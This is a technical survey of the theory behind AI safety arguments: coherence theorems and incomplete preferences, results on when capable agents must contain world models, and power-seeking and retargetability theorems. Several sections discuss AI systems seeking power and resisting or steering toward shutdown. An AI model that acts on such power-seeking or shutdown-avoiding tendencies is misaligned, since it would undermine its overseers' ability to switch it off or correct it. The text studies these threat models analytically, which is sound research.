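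The closest match is the Complete Class Theorem, from statistical decision theory. Suppose the delivery robot does not know whether a bridge is open. Going by the bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 60 if it is closed. The main road takes 30 minutes either way, and a back lane takes 40. The road dominates the lane because it is faster in both cases, so the lane is never the best choice. If the probability that the bridge is open is p, the expected time by the bridge is 60 − 50p minutes, so the bridge is best when p is above 0.6 and the road when p is below 0.6. According to the theorem, which generalises this pattern, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible situation a nonzero probability.

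The theorem gives us the probabilities, but we had to supply the delivery times in minutes, which rank the results completely and transitively. If the robot also cared about damage to parcels, and had preferential gaps between faster and gentler deliveries, its ranking would be incomplete and the theorem would not apply.

Shah agrees with this reading but considers the mistake harmless, since premise 1 is true once we add "if the agent has complete and transitive preferences". Thornley answers that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was meant to establish. Thornley is right about steering systems, because a target set leaves most of the ranking unspecified, so adding the condition means assuming what we hoped to derive. Shah's amended premise is enough only if we have another reason to think that the system ranks everything.

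The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps argues for completeness, but the argument works only if the agent does not follow a rule like Thornley's. The book's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to predict behaviour, but finds a different problem with the argument for continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This agent violates continuity and may seem foolish, but it has not suffered a sure loss, because each penny reduces a risk. So even if avoiding exploitation requires every axiom except continuity, a capable system could still give one aim lexicographic priority over another.

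### Would a capable system fill in its own gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Suppose David and John have a pizza and can each veto trading it for another. There is a 40% chance that they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and a 60% chance that they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. They never trade, because John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni.

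John and David sign a contract before they know how the evening will start. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy. David rolls a die and, if it shows 3 or more, gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The chance of anchovy stays at 60%, but the 40% chance of mushroom becomes a 40% chance of pepperoni. David's expected score rises from 2.2 to 2.6, and John's from 1.4 to 1.8.

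The contract also lets us represent the AI's preferences with a utility function. If the die shows 3 or more, the AI ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If it shows 1 or 2, the AI still has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but it prefers both to mushroom, so we can treat those two toppings as tied. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot compare a third with either. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise utility.

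Even if this is right, it establishes less than the theorems usually need. The construction sorts options into tied groups and numbers the groups in order. As we saw with the coin-toss gambles, numbers that represent only an order do not determine how an agent chooses between lotteries.

Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the setup is odd, because the AI ignores later trades when it considers an offer but signs the contract entirely for the sake of later trades. They suggest this can happen when a designer, evolution or a training process sets a short-sighted system's preferences in advance.

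Thornley thinks the argument depends on this oddity. If an AI can foresee the trades, it can compare whole sequences and get the pepperoni without a contract. If it can't foresee them, it won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A foresighted designer might still change them, but only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the AI must choose mushroom or anchovy. There is a 50% chance that it will then be able to get an improved mushroom pizza only if it chose anchovy, and a 50% chance that it will be able to get an improved anchovy pizza only if it chose mushroom. If it chooses mushroom with probability p, it misses an improved version of the pizza it chose with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the chances are instead 60% for the improved mushroom and 40% for the improved anchovy, always choosing anchovy reduces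 this probability to 40%.

Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which trades will come, but an AI can plan with probabilities. In the sweetening pump, let q be the chance that the AI is offered pepperoni after it has accepted anchovy. If the AI would accept the pepperoni, taking the anchovy gives David an expected score of 3 − q and John an expected score of 1 + 2q. When q is at least 0.5, taking the anchovy is better than keeping mushroom for David and no worse for John, so the AI should take it. When q is lower, taking the anchovy is better for David but worse for John, so either choice is acceptable. Uncertainty alone therefore does not force the AI to fill the gaps in its preferences.

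### Choosing well with incomplete preferences

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turns Thornley's idea into theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable if they follow a suitable rule.

The rule builds on one by Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, the agent discards every option that is worse than another available one, then anything tied with an option it has already discarded. For example, if an AI prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and ranks onion equal to mushroom, it discards both mushroom and onion when pepperoni is available, even if it has never compared onion with pepperoni. To guarantee that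 an option is left, the agent's preferences don't need to be complete or even transitive, but they must contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans and also takes earlier plans into account. Among the plans that pass the test now, the agent may choose any that no other plan dominated earlier. An AI that has given up pepperoni for anchovy therefore must not go on to mushroom, because the plan of keeping pepperoni dominated that plan earlier.

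Whether this is enough depends on how the agent plans, and decision theorists disagree about how it should plan. A naive agent follows whichever plan looks best at each step. A sophisticated agent works backwards from its last choice to predict what it will do at each stage, and considers only plans that it will carry out. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later prefer something else.

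Petersen proves that naive agents who follow the rule are invulnerable when they know what each choice leads to. They are also invulnerable under uncertainty if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The theorem does not need this restriction for sophisticated agents, though Bradley's original rule is not enough. Resolute agents are invulnerable almost by definition, because they never carry out a plan that looked worse than another at the start.

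Resolute choice can also protect agents that violate independence. Suppose we run Allais's lottery in two stages. If the ticket number is 35 or higher, the player gets nothing. If it is lower, the player chooses between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the remaining 34 tickets. Someone who makes the common choices in Allais's example would plan to gamble, but may want the certain money once a low number comes up. A sophisticated player who foresees this might pay a dollar beforehand to remove the certain option. A resolute player with the same preferences gambles without paying the dollar. Whether an agent wastes money in a money pump therefore depends on how it plans as well as on its preferences.

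Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. But philosophers still disagree about which rule such agents should follow under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds a mushroom pizza and which holds an anchovy pizza, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that we must prefer the right-hand box, because it offers the same chance of each pizza plus a dollar. A rival principle permits choosing either box, because however the coin lands, we are comparing one pizza with a different pizza plus a dollar, and we may have no preference between them.

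### Do the gaps survive in practice?

An agent could follow Petersen's rule and still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. Wentworth thinks it happens immediately, because the agent chooses a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that would have led to that plan.

The evening with two possible starting pizzas supports this. If the AI never trades, the average scores are 2.2 for David and 1.4 for John. If it accepts both trades, they are 2.4 and 2.2. Both people do better, so a planning AI will not choose the first plan. It can also accept only the anchovy, which gives 3 and 1, or only the pepperoni, which gives 1.6 and 2.6. Each of these three remaining plans is best for some weighting of David's and John's scores. For example, accepting both trades is best if the two count equally. In any finite problem where utility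 functions represent both people's preferences and the AI can randomise between plans, every plan that no other plan dominates maximises some weighted sum of their scores, so one cannot infer from a single such plan that the agent is not a maximiser.

Petersen replies that the choice of plan was still open. If a mule cannot compare hay with water and walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we cannot infer that it prefers hay. New choices can reveal that a preference is missing. If the AI sometimes picks pepperoni and sometimes anchovy, even after the anchovy improves slightly, no complete ranking of the pizzas predicts its choices.

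Within a single plan, the agent behaves like a maximiser, but we don't know in advance which utility function it will appear to have. A theorem about maximisers can therefore apply to the plan if its conclusion holds for every weighting of the agent's aims. If the agent starts afresh for each task, with no plan covering all of them, there may be no single weighting that fits its behaviour.

The agent's gaps can narrow when it receives offers it never considered. Suppose the AI chooses anchovy over pepperoni, believing the choice is final, and someone then unexpectedly offers mushroom. It has already passed up pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, so it must keep the anchovy, as if it preferred anchovy to mushroom. Petersen proves a limit on this narrowing. If the options divide into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and none in different classes, its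 choice will always remain arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. Not every set of options divides this way. Wentworth and Lorell's full menu also includes sausage, which David and John both like best. The AI can compare sausage with both mushroom and anchovy, but it can't compare mushroom with anchovy, so Petersen's limit doesn't apply.

Thornley also concedes that the AI may have no reason to keep its preference gaps. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because a changed agent would make choices that the present one considers worse. But if someone gave the AI a preference for anchovy over pepperoni, it would start choosing anchovy every time, which is no worse by its present preferences.

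Wentworth worries that an agent with a preferential gap between being shut down and continuing might pick a plan that includes one of them and then work to bring it about. Petersen agrees that invulnerability does not make an agent shutdownable. Thornley's proposal to train agents with incomplete preferences adds further conditions to make them shutdownable.

An observer may also be unable to tell whether a steering system's preferences are incomplete. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) show that when observers cannot choose which sets of options people face, dropping the completeness assumption makes it computationally hard to test whether people's choices fit any preference at all.

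### What would justify the shortcut

The simplest way to justify treating a steering system as a maximiser is to show that something has given it a complete ranking. Reinforcement learning comes close to this, because it gives each attempt at a task a numerical score. If training continued until no policy had a higher average score, the resulting policy would maximise expected reward in the training environment, and we would not need a coherence argument. But Levine's warning about reading reward as utility still applies outside the training conditions, and we cannot infer from the reward which of two trajectories with the same score the system prefers.

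Another possibility is that competition removes agents that waste resources. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) argues that pressure towards coherence could act through self-modification or through competition with more coherent rivals. One commenter imagined a classroom stock market where the students only want the prices to show funny numbers, so nobody takes the many easy profits. Another replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to those who did want profits. The reply works because the students need money to keep trading. A system that doesn't risk losing something it needs to keep operating would not face the same pressure.

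Bales doubts that competitive pressure is strong enough to produce full coherence. An agent vulnerable to a money pump loses no money unless someone runs the pump, and avoiding every possible pump takes computing power that could go to something more useful. Company boards survive in competitive markets although they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Bales expects competition to make AI systems behave more like maximisers, but not completely, and mainly in situations they often meet.

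Pressure against exploitation also does not favour a maximiser over an agent that follows Petersen's rule, because neither suffers sure losses. It would lead to complete preferences only with a further assumption about how the system chooses. As in Wentworth and Lorell's argument, the system might consider one trade at a time while a training process adjusts its preferences in advance, based on which offers are more likely. Or training might favour complete preferences because they are simpler. One critic of Petersen's result argues that agents with complete preferences are easier to build because they don't need a special rule to avoid losses.

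The shortcut works best for a system under strong selection for a single result. A delivery robot that regularly takes the less reliable route will lose parcels even if nobody tries to exploit it. If the makers test many robots and keep only those that deliver most often, the ones they keep will come close to maximising the probability of delivery, and so expected utility, on routes like those tested. But if nobody presses the off switch during testing, this selection does not favour robots that ignore the switch over robots that obey it.

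## When a steering system must contain a world model

Several theorems about AI safety assume an agent that predicts the effects of its actions. For example, one of the shutdown theorems relies on a condition called Backward Induction, under which an agent chooses now by taking into account what it will choose later. We cannot infer such foresight from a system's target set, because the set doesn't include what the system knows. But we might be able to derive it from the system's competence, since it is hard to see how a system could keep reaching its targets without some information about how its surroundings respond.

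A world model is information of this kind, whether it is inside a system or recoverable from the system's behaviour. Other writers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. The results below also use "model" in different senses, and the sense determines how useful each result is to a safety theorem.

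### Competence at many goals

The most informative result is the one Levine describes, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that an agent that does well enough on a varied set of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that every state can be reached from every other. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes one of at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change.

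A simple goal is a set of states to reach now, at the next step or eventually, and it may also specify actions. A larger goal can consist of a sequence of simple goals, or of several alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

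The agent's policy maps each combination of goal and history to an action. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could achieve. This is a regret bound, and δ is the failure rate.

Richens and colleagues do not require the agent to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern or Savage axioms. The delivery robot that settles for a 90% route when a 95% one is available falls about 5% short of the best, so it is competent at this goal if δ is 0.06. The regret bound is still a loose form of maximisation, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy for each goal.

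### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the delivery robot works at a yard with a sticky gate. The robot is either inside or outside, and it can go forward or back. Going back from inside always takes it outside. Going forward from outside takes it inside with probability p, and otherwise the gate sticks. Going forward from inside, or back from outside, changes nothing. We do not know p, but we can give the robot goals and watch what it does.

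The robot starts inside, and we offer it two alternatives. It can go forward first and succeed if the gate opens on each of its next r attempts, or go back first and succeed if the gate sticks on its next attempt. The first move does not affect the gate and only shows us which alternative the robot has chosen. The best chance of success is p^r for the first alternative and 1 − p for the second.

Suppose the robot always picks the more likely alternative, and it chooses the first when r is 7 and the second when r is 8. The first choice shows that p^7 is at least 1 − p, so p is at least about 0.797. The second shows that p^8 is at most 1 − p, so p is at most about 0.812. If p is 0.8, the robot will make these choices, because 0.8^7 is 0.210, 0.8^8 is 0.168, and 1 − p is 0.2. We have narrowed p to a range about 0.015 wide without watching any attempts at the gate. If the robot might fall up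 to 10% short of the best, the same two choices still place p between 0.789 and 0.819.

These simple alternatives come from Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Richens and colleagues use slightly more complicated ones, in which the agent bets on whether an event will happen at most k times or more than k times in a given number of attempts. With ten attempts at our gate, the chance of more than seven openings is 68%, and of more than eight, 38%. A robot that picks the likelier side therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k goes from 7 to 8. This switch shows that the median number of openings is 8 out of 10, so we estimate that the gate opens with probability 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment.

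### How the error shrinks

If an agent is competent at all goals up to depth n, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt adds two (getting into position, then getting the right result) and the opening move adds one. For our gate, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.13 for ten attempts and 0.013 for a thousand.

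Deep goals can keep the error small even when the robot performs poorly. If the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with a thousand attempts, the error is still at most 0.04. This is because the robot must pick a side for every value of k, and when k is far from the median, one side has almost no chance of success. Even a poorly performing robot would exceed its regret bound if it picked that side.

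Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Using goals of depth 50, they recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.157 from agents trained on 500 steps of experience, and 0.034 from agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked. These agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that we can extract a model from behaviour, but is not evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

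The theorem covers agents of any design, but it establishes only that the policy contains the information in a world model. An enormous table listing an action for every goal and history would contain it too. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. A safety theorem that relies on the agent's foresight must therefore also assume that the agent uses this information when it chooses.

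Even so, this is more than Savage's theorem provides. We may be able to fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing, whereas the procedure here recovers the environment's true probabilities. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant for agents with false beliefs. If an agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. This could help distinguish a robot that ignores its off switch from one that misunderstands it, but the variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

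### Agents with one-step goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern only the next state. If we tell our robot to be inside the yard after its next move, it should go forward whether the gate opens 1% or 99% of the time, so it needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to succeed.

The general proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. So no procedure could use behaviour on one-step goals, even perfect behaviour, to narrow down the value of any single transition probability.

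### Why a thermostat escapes

A thermostat with a fixed target of 20 °C turns the heater on below 20 and off otherwise. It is a good steering system, but we cannot give it any other goal, so we have only one policy to examine. That policy is the same whether the heater warms the room by a degree in 90% of the minutes it runs or in 30% of them, so we cannot infer the heater's reliability from it.

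Adding a dial to the thermostat does little to make a world model necessary, because the rule "heat when below the setting" works for every target. The thermostat's behaviour would reveal something about the heater only if it had to choose correctly between goals such as warming the room in at least eight of the next ten minutes and warming it in fewer than eight. Its task does not require this.

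A system could therefore withstand every disturbance we can think of on its way to one target set and still fall outside the theorem. An AI system that follows written instructions is a better candidate, because it takes goals as inputs. We would still have to check that it is competent at the right ones. The proof needs only a small family of goals for each transition, but people rarely ask a coding agent to choose between seven successes in a row and one failure. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the general point that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

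Some systems must infer their task from experience. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the goal input and considers an agent that observes only its own trajectory. Any information about the world must then be in the agent's memory, so the theorem has to be about what the memory retains rather than how the policy changes with the goal.

### Average competence and random choices

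The regret bound must hold for every goal up to the given depth, which no real system is likely to achieve. Nayebi shows that low average regret over the test goals is enough, even if the agent sometimes chooses at random. In the bet on more than seven openings, the two sides have chances of 68% and 32%. An agent that always picked the worse side would fall 52% short of the best success rate, so an agent that falls only 5% short must be picking the worse side about one time in ten, and the observer can still tell which side is likelier. When a bet is close to even, picking the worse side barely lowers the success rate, so we can infer little about the agent's choice from low regret.

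Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that randomise, but the extension still requires competence at every goal and needs δ to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" would achieve at least half the best success rate, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Deterministic agents can't toss a coin, which is why the original theorem holds at much higher failure rates.

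### When the agent cannot see everything

Real systems seldom see the full state of their surroundings. Suppose someone sometimes bolts a gate, and the gate looks the same bolted or unbolted. A robot that saw the gate being bolted should bet differently on getting through than one that did not, even if both now see the same thing. A robot whose memory does not distinguish these two histories must bet badly after at least one of them. Nayebi uses this argument to prove that an agent with low average regret must remember differences that would reverse a confident bet.

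The probabilities are harder to recover. If we ask only whether an event is more likely than not, an agent will give the same answer for a 60% chance and a 90% chance. Repeated attempts solved this problem in the fully observed case, but hidden conditions may change between attempts. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to every such even-odds bet can leave the probabilities undetermined. We can instead let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If it prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% lottery, the event's probability is between 70% and 80%, provided the agent chooses well.

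Cifuentes keeps the repeated attempts and shows that the theorem still holds under partial observation if the goals refer to the true states. The competence involved is odd, because the agent need only choose the right opening move and then wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might fail if delay were penalised. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world at all. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal at such goals while knowing nothing about how the states change.

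### Rare and irreversible events

Two of the less prominent conditions matter a great deal for shutdown. The error bound gives little information about rare events, and someone pressing the off switch may well have a probability as low as 0.001. For an event that rare, the bound is about 0.001 even with a thousand attempts and δ at 0.1. The error can be as large as the probability, so the agent need not know whether the event can happen at all.

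The other condition is that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot that is never restarted cannot leave the off state, so an environment with permanent shutdown does not meet this condition. The proof also uses goals that repeat the same transition many times, and a robot cannot repeat a transition that shuts it down permanently. We therefore cannot use the theorem to show that a capable agent's policy contains the probability that a button press will stop it for good. Nayebi's bets against a lottery do not need repetition, so they might show this instead, but only for an agent that is already competent at bets about its own shutdown.

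### The good regulator theorem

As early as 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker result. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy, but that policy could be to do the same thing in every state.

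In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, by changing what "model" means. They consider deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. An observer first chooses a good set, which is all the acceptable combinations of the system's state and its surroundings' state. The system is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty part, called a regulating set, that the system and its surroundings never leave once they are in it.

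Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 22 °C or above and on at 20 °C or below. Starting with the heater on at 20, the system moves to on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21, then returns to on at 20. If the acceptable range is 19 to 25 °C, these four combinations of heater state and temperature form a regulating set.

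We can now interpret each of the thermostat's internal states as a belief that the room is at one of the temperatures paired with that state in the regulating set. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21, and when it is off, that the room is at 21 or 22. These beliefs change as they should. With the heater on, a room at 20 or 21 will be at 21 or 22 a minute later. If the sensor then reads 22, the thermostat switches the heater off, and its new belief is 21 or 22. This is less precise than the reading, which the definition allows, but it does not rule out any temperature that might be true.

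Virgo and colleagues prove that a system is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, exactly when we can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is satisfied. The proof doesn't require a regret bound or a choice of goals, so this theorem covers the thermostat that the first theorem did not. It also covers the AI that guards a chess position, which Flint's definition excludes.

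The drawback is that the model depends partly on the observer's choices. Our thermostat has other regulating sets within the same range. The largest one pairs "on" with every temperature from 19 to 24 and "off" with every temperature from 20 to 25. An observer who used that set would attribute much vaguer beliefs to the same device. The observer also decides which temperatures are acceptable and where the thermostat ends and the room begins. As in other work that treats systems as if they were agents, the dynamics alone do not determine a single interpretation.

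Some of these models are also trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and regulates the door just by being there. The theorem applies, so we can say that the doorstop believes the door is in one of its acceptable positions, but this belief never changes. A detective who rules out suspects as clues come in is at the other extreme, and the beliefs we attribute to the detective reflect real knowledge of the case. A steering system could be anywhere between the two, and we can't tell where from the fact that it is a good regulator.

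### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, about controllers that cancel disturbances. Suppose waves rock a boat to the left and right on alternate seconds, and a motor has to keep a camera level. Once the motor has settled, it leans the camera right, then left, in time with the waves. It seems natural to say that the motor contains a model of the sea.

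*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. Under its definition, one system models another if we can assign each state of the modelled system to a state of the model, using every state of the model, so that the two stay in step. Here we assign every state of the sea that tips the boat left to "lean right", and every state that tips it right to "lean left". If we let the sea run for a second and then look up the motor's state, we get the same answer as if we look up the motor's state first and then let the motor run for a second. The model is a simplified copy of the sea, because many states of the water correspond to each state of the motor.

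The principle depends on strong assumptions. From any starting point, the whole arrangement of sea, camera and motor must eventually reach the target and stay there. Once it is there, the motor must run without responding to any readings. These assumptions imply that the motor models the whole arrangement. To show that it models the sea alone, we must also assume that the state of the sea determines the state of everything else, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in practice.

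The Bayesian interpretation reverses the assignment. When the motor is leaning right, we interpret it as believing that the sea is in one of the states that tip the boat left. Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently over time, under a version of Bayesian updating that tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are. This version is very limited, because the motor uses no evidence and the beliefs assigned to its different states never overlap.

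Our thermostat does not fit this pattern, because its two beliefs overlap at 21 °C and it keeps responding to readings while the room is within the acceptable range. Baltieri and colleagues note that any controller that has to correct for noise within a margin of error breaks the assumption that it runs on its own. Many practical steering systems correct for noise in this way, so the good regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues is safer to apply to them.

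Neither result shows that the system compares the effects of different actions. We worked out the thermostat's beliefs from what happens when it follows its usual rule. To find out what would happen if the heater stayed on at 24 °C, we have to use the room's dynamics, which the observer supplied. Of the results here, only those that assume competence at many goals show that the system's own policy contains information about actions it does not usually take.

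## Power-seeking theorems without utility maximisation

A world model predicts the outcomes of a system's actions, but not which outcome the system will pursue. One group of theorems is an attempt to work around this by describing what a system would do under most of the goals it could have. If nearly all of those goals would lead the system to stay switched on, it may not matter much which one it has.

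### Keeping options open

The best-known result of this kind is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Their agent moves between finitely many states, each with a fixed reward. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is less than 1. Thorstad (2026) gives a plain account of the model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Every policy has a visit distribution, which lists the discounted number of times the agent will be in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by that state's reward. The agent follows a policy with the highest value.

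Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the value the agent can expect to achieve from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward at s, because power concerns only what the agent can still influence. The factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

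Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of a single reward, 0.5. An agent in a corridor can enter either of two rooms and stay there, so its power is the average of the larger of two rewards, about 0.67.

The theorem about behaviour compares two actions that lead to separate regions, neither of which the agent can reach by any third action. The first region contains a copy of the second if we can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that every visit distribution available in the second becomes one available in the first. If it does, then for any reward function, at least as many permutations of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself, so another region can easily contain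 a copy of it. In this sense, most reward functions favour staying on.

This argument uses only one property of maximisation, which is that swapping the rewards of two states also swaps which policies are best. Many other decision rules have this property.

### Pac-Man's six utility functions

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, build a more general theorem on this observation. Their first example comes from the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player at once if he goes left, but he can end up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right. The six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes make up an orbit. The table gives the choices of a maximiser, a minimiser (which picks the outcome with the lowest utility) and a satisficer (which picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3).

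| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | apple | ghost or cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | cherry | ghost or apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple | ghost or cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry | ghost or apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | ghost | cherry or apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | ghost | cherry or apple |

The maximiser avoids the ghost in four of the six rows, and so does the minimiser, although it has the opposite goal.

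To generalise, we replace the utility function with any parameter θ that we can permute. The parameter space Θ contains all the values of θ we allow, and the orbit of θ contains all its permuted versions in Θ. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. In our example, A contains the ghost and B contains the two fruits. We write f(A | θ) for the probability that the system ends up in A when its parameter is θ, and say that θ favours A if f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ).

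A system is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For the maximiser, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry turns every setting that favours the ghost into one that favours fruit. No permutation does the reverse, because four settings favour fruit and only two favour the ghost. If a system is simply retargetable from A to B, at least as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A.

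For a stronger guarantee, we need several permutations. A system is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, we can choose n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new settings are all in Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different old ones.

Turner and Tadepalli use a counting argument to prove that if a system is n-retargetable from A to B, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. Suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations sends these to k distinct settings, because a permutation never sends two settings to the same place. The first two conditions ensure that all of the resulting settings favour B and belong to the orbit, and the third ensures that the n groups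 do not overlap. The orbit therefore contains at least n × k settings that favour B.

In the Pac-Man table, k is 2 for the maximiser. Swapping the ghost with the cherry turns the first two rows into the third and fifth, and swapping the ghost with the apple turns them into the sixth and fourth. These are the four rows in which the maximiser gets fruit.

The proof never uses a ranking of lotteries, and θ need not be a utility function. The theorem can therefore apply to systems that are not expected-utility maximisers. This is the second of our three routes, in which the proof works without the expected-utility assumption. We still have to show, from facts about the system, that it is retargetable.

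### Which decision rules qualify

Turner and Tadepalli also prove that a large family of rules is retargetable, including every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. For these rules, the ratio is at least n if B contains n copies of A and the swaps that produce the copies leave the full set of options unchanged. Besides maximisers, minimisers and satisficers, the family includes agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and agents that choose at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with expected utility. It also includes quantilisers, which choose at random from, say, the top tenth of all options.

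These agents need not be expected-utility maximisers, but the tendency can be weak. In the table, the satisficer is certain to avoid the ghost in two rows and has an even chance of dying in the other four. It still satisfies the theorem's conclusion, because dying is never more likely than surviving and ties count for neither side.

An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random, ignoring its utilities, gets fruit two times out of three. No choice of utilities makes the ghost more likely than fruit, so there is nothing to retarget and the agent meets the definition trivially. The formal definition therefore includes agents that would not ordinarily be called retargetable. Picking a random outcome still takes skill, since a Pac-Man who moved at random would usually die early. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning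 the steering wheel at random.

The "stubborn" rule picks the ghost in all six settings. No permutation changes that, so the rule is not retargetable and the theorem does not apply.

Stubbornness gets Pac-Man killed, but we want it in a robot's response to its off switch. Suppose our delivery robot shuts down whenever someone presses the switch, whichever address we have given it. Its response is then stubborn with respect to the address, so the theorem gives us no reason to expect the robot to resist shutdown, though it also doesn't help us build such a robot.

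### A steering system with five end states

An invented warehouse robot illustrates how the theorem applies to a steering system. The robot ends each shift either shut down or running in one of four loading bays. A dial selects one of these five end states as the robot's target. Wherever the robot starts, it reaches its target with probability 0.6 and each of the other four states with probability 0.1.

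The robot ends up on, rather than off, with probability 0.4 if we set the dial to "shut down" and 0.9 if we set it to any of the four bays. It is therefore more likely to end up on than off for four of the five targets.

This matches the theorem with n = 4. Each of the four permutations swaps "shut down" with a different bay, which turns the only setting that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. The four resulting settings are all different, and the dial includes all of them.

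In place of a utility function, we used an adjustable target and the fact that the robot responds to it. We did not assume that the robot has beliefs or ranks the states it misses. It fails 40% of the time, and we did not ask whether it could do better.

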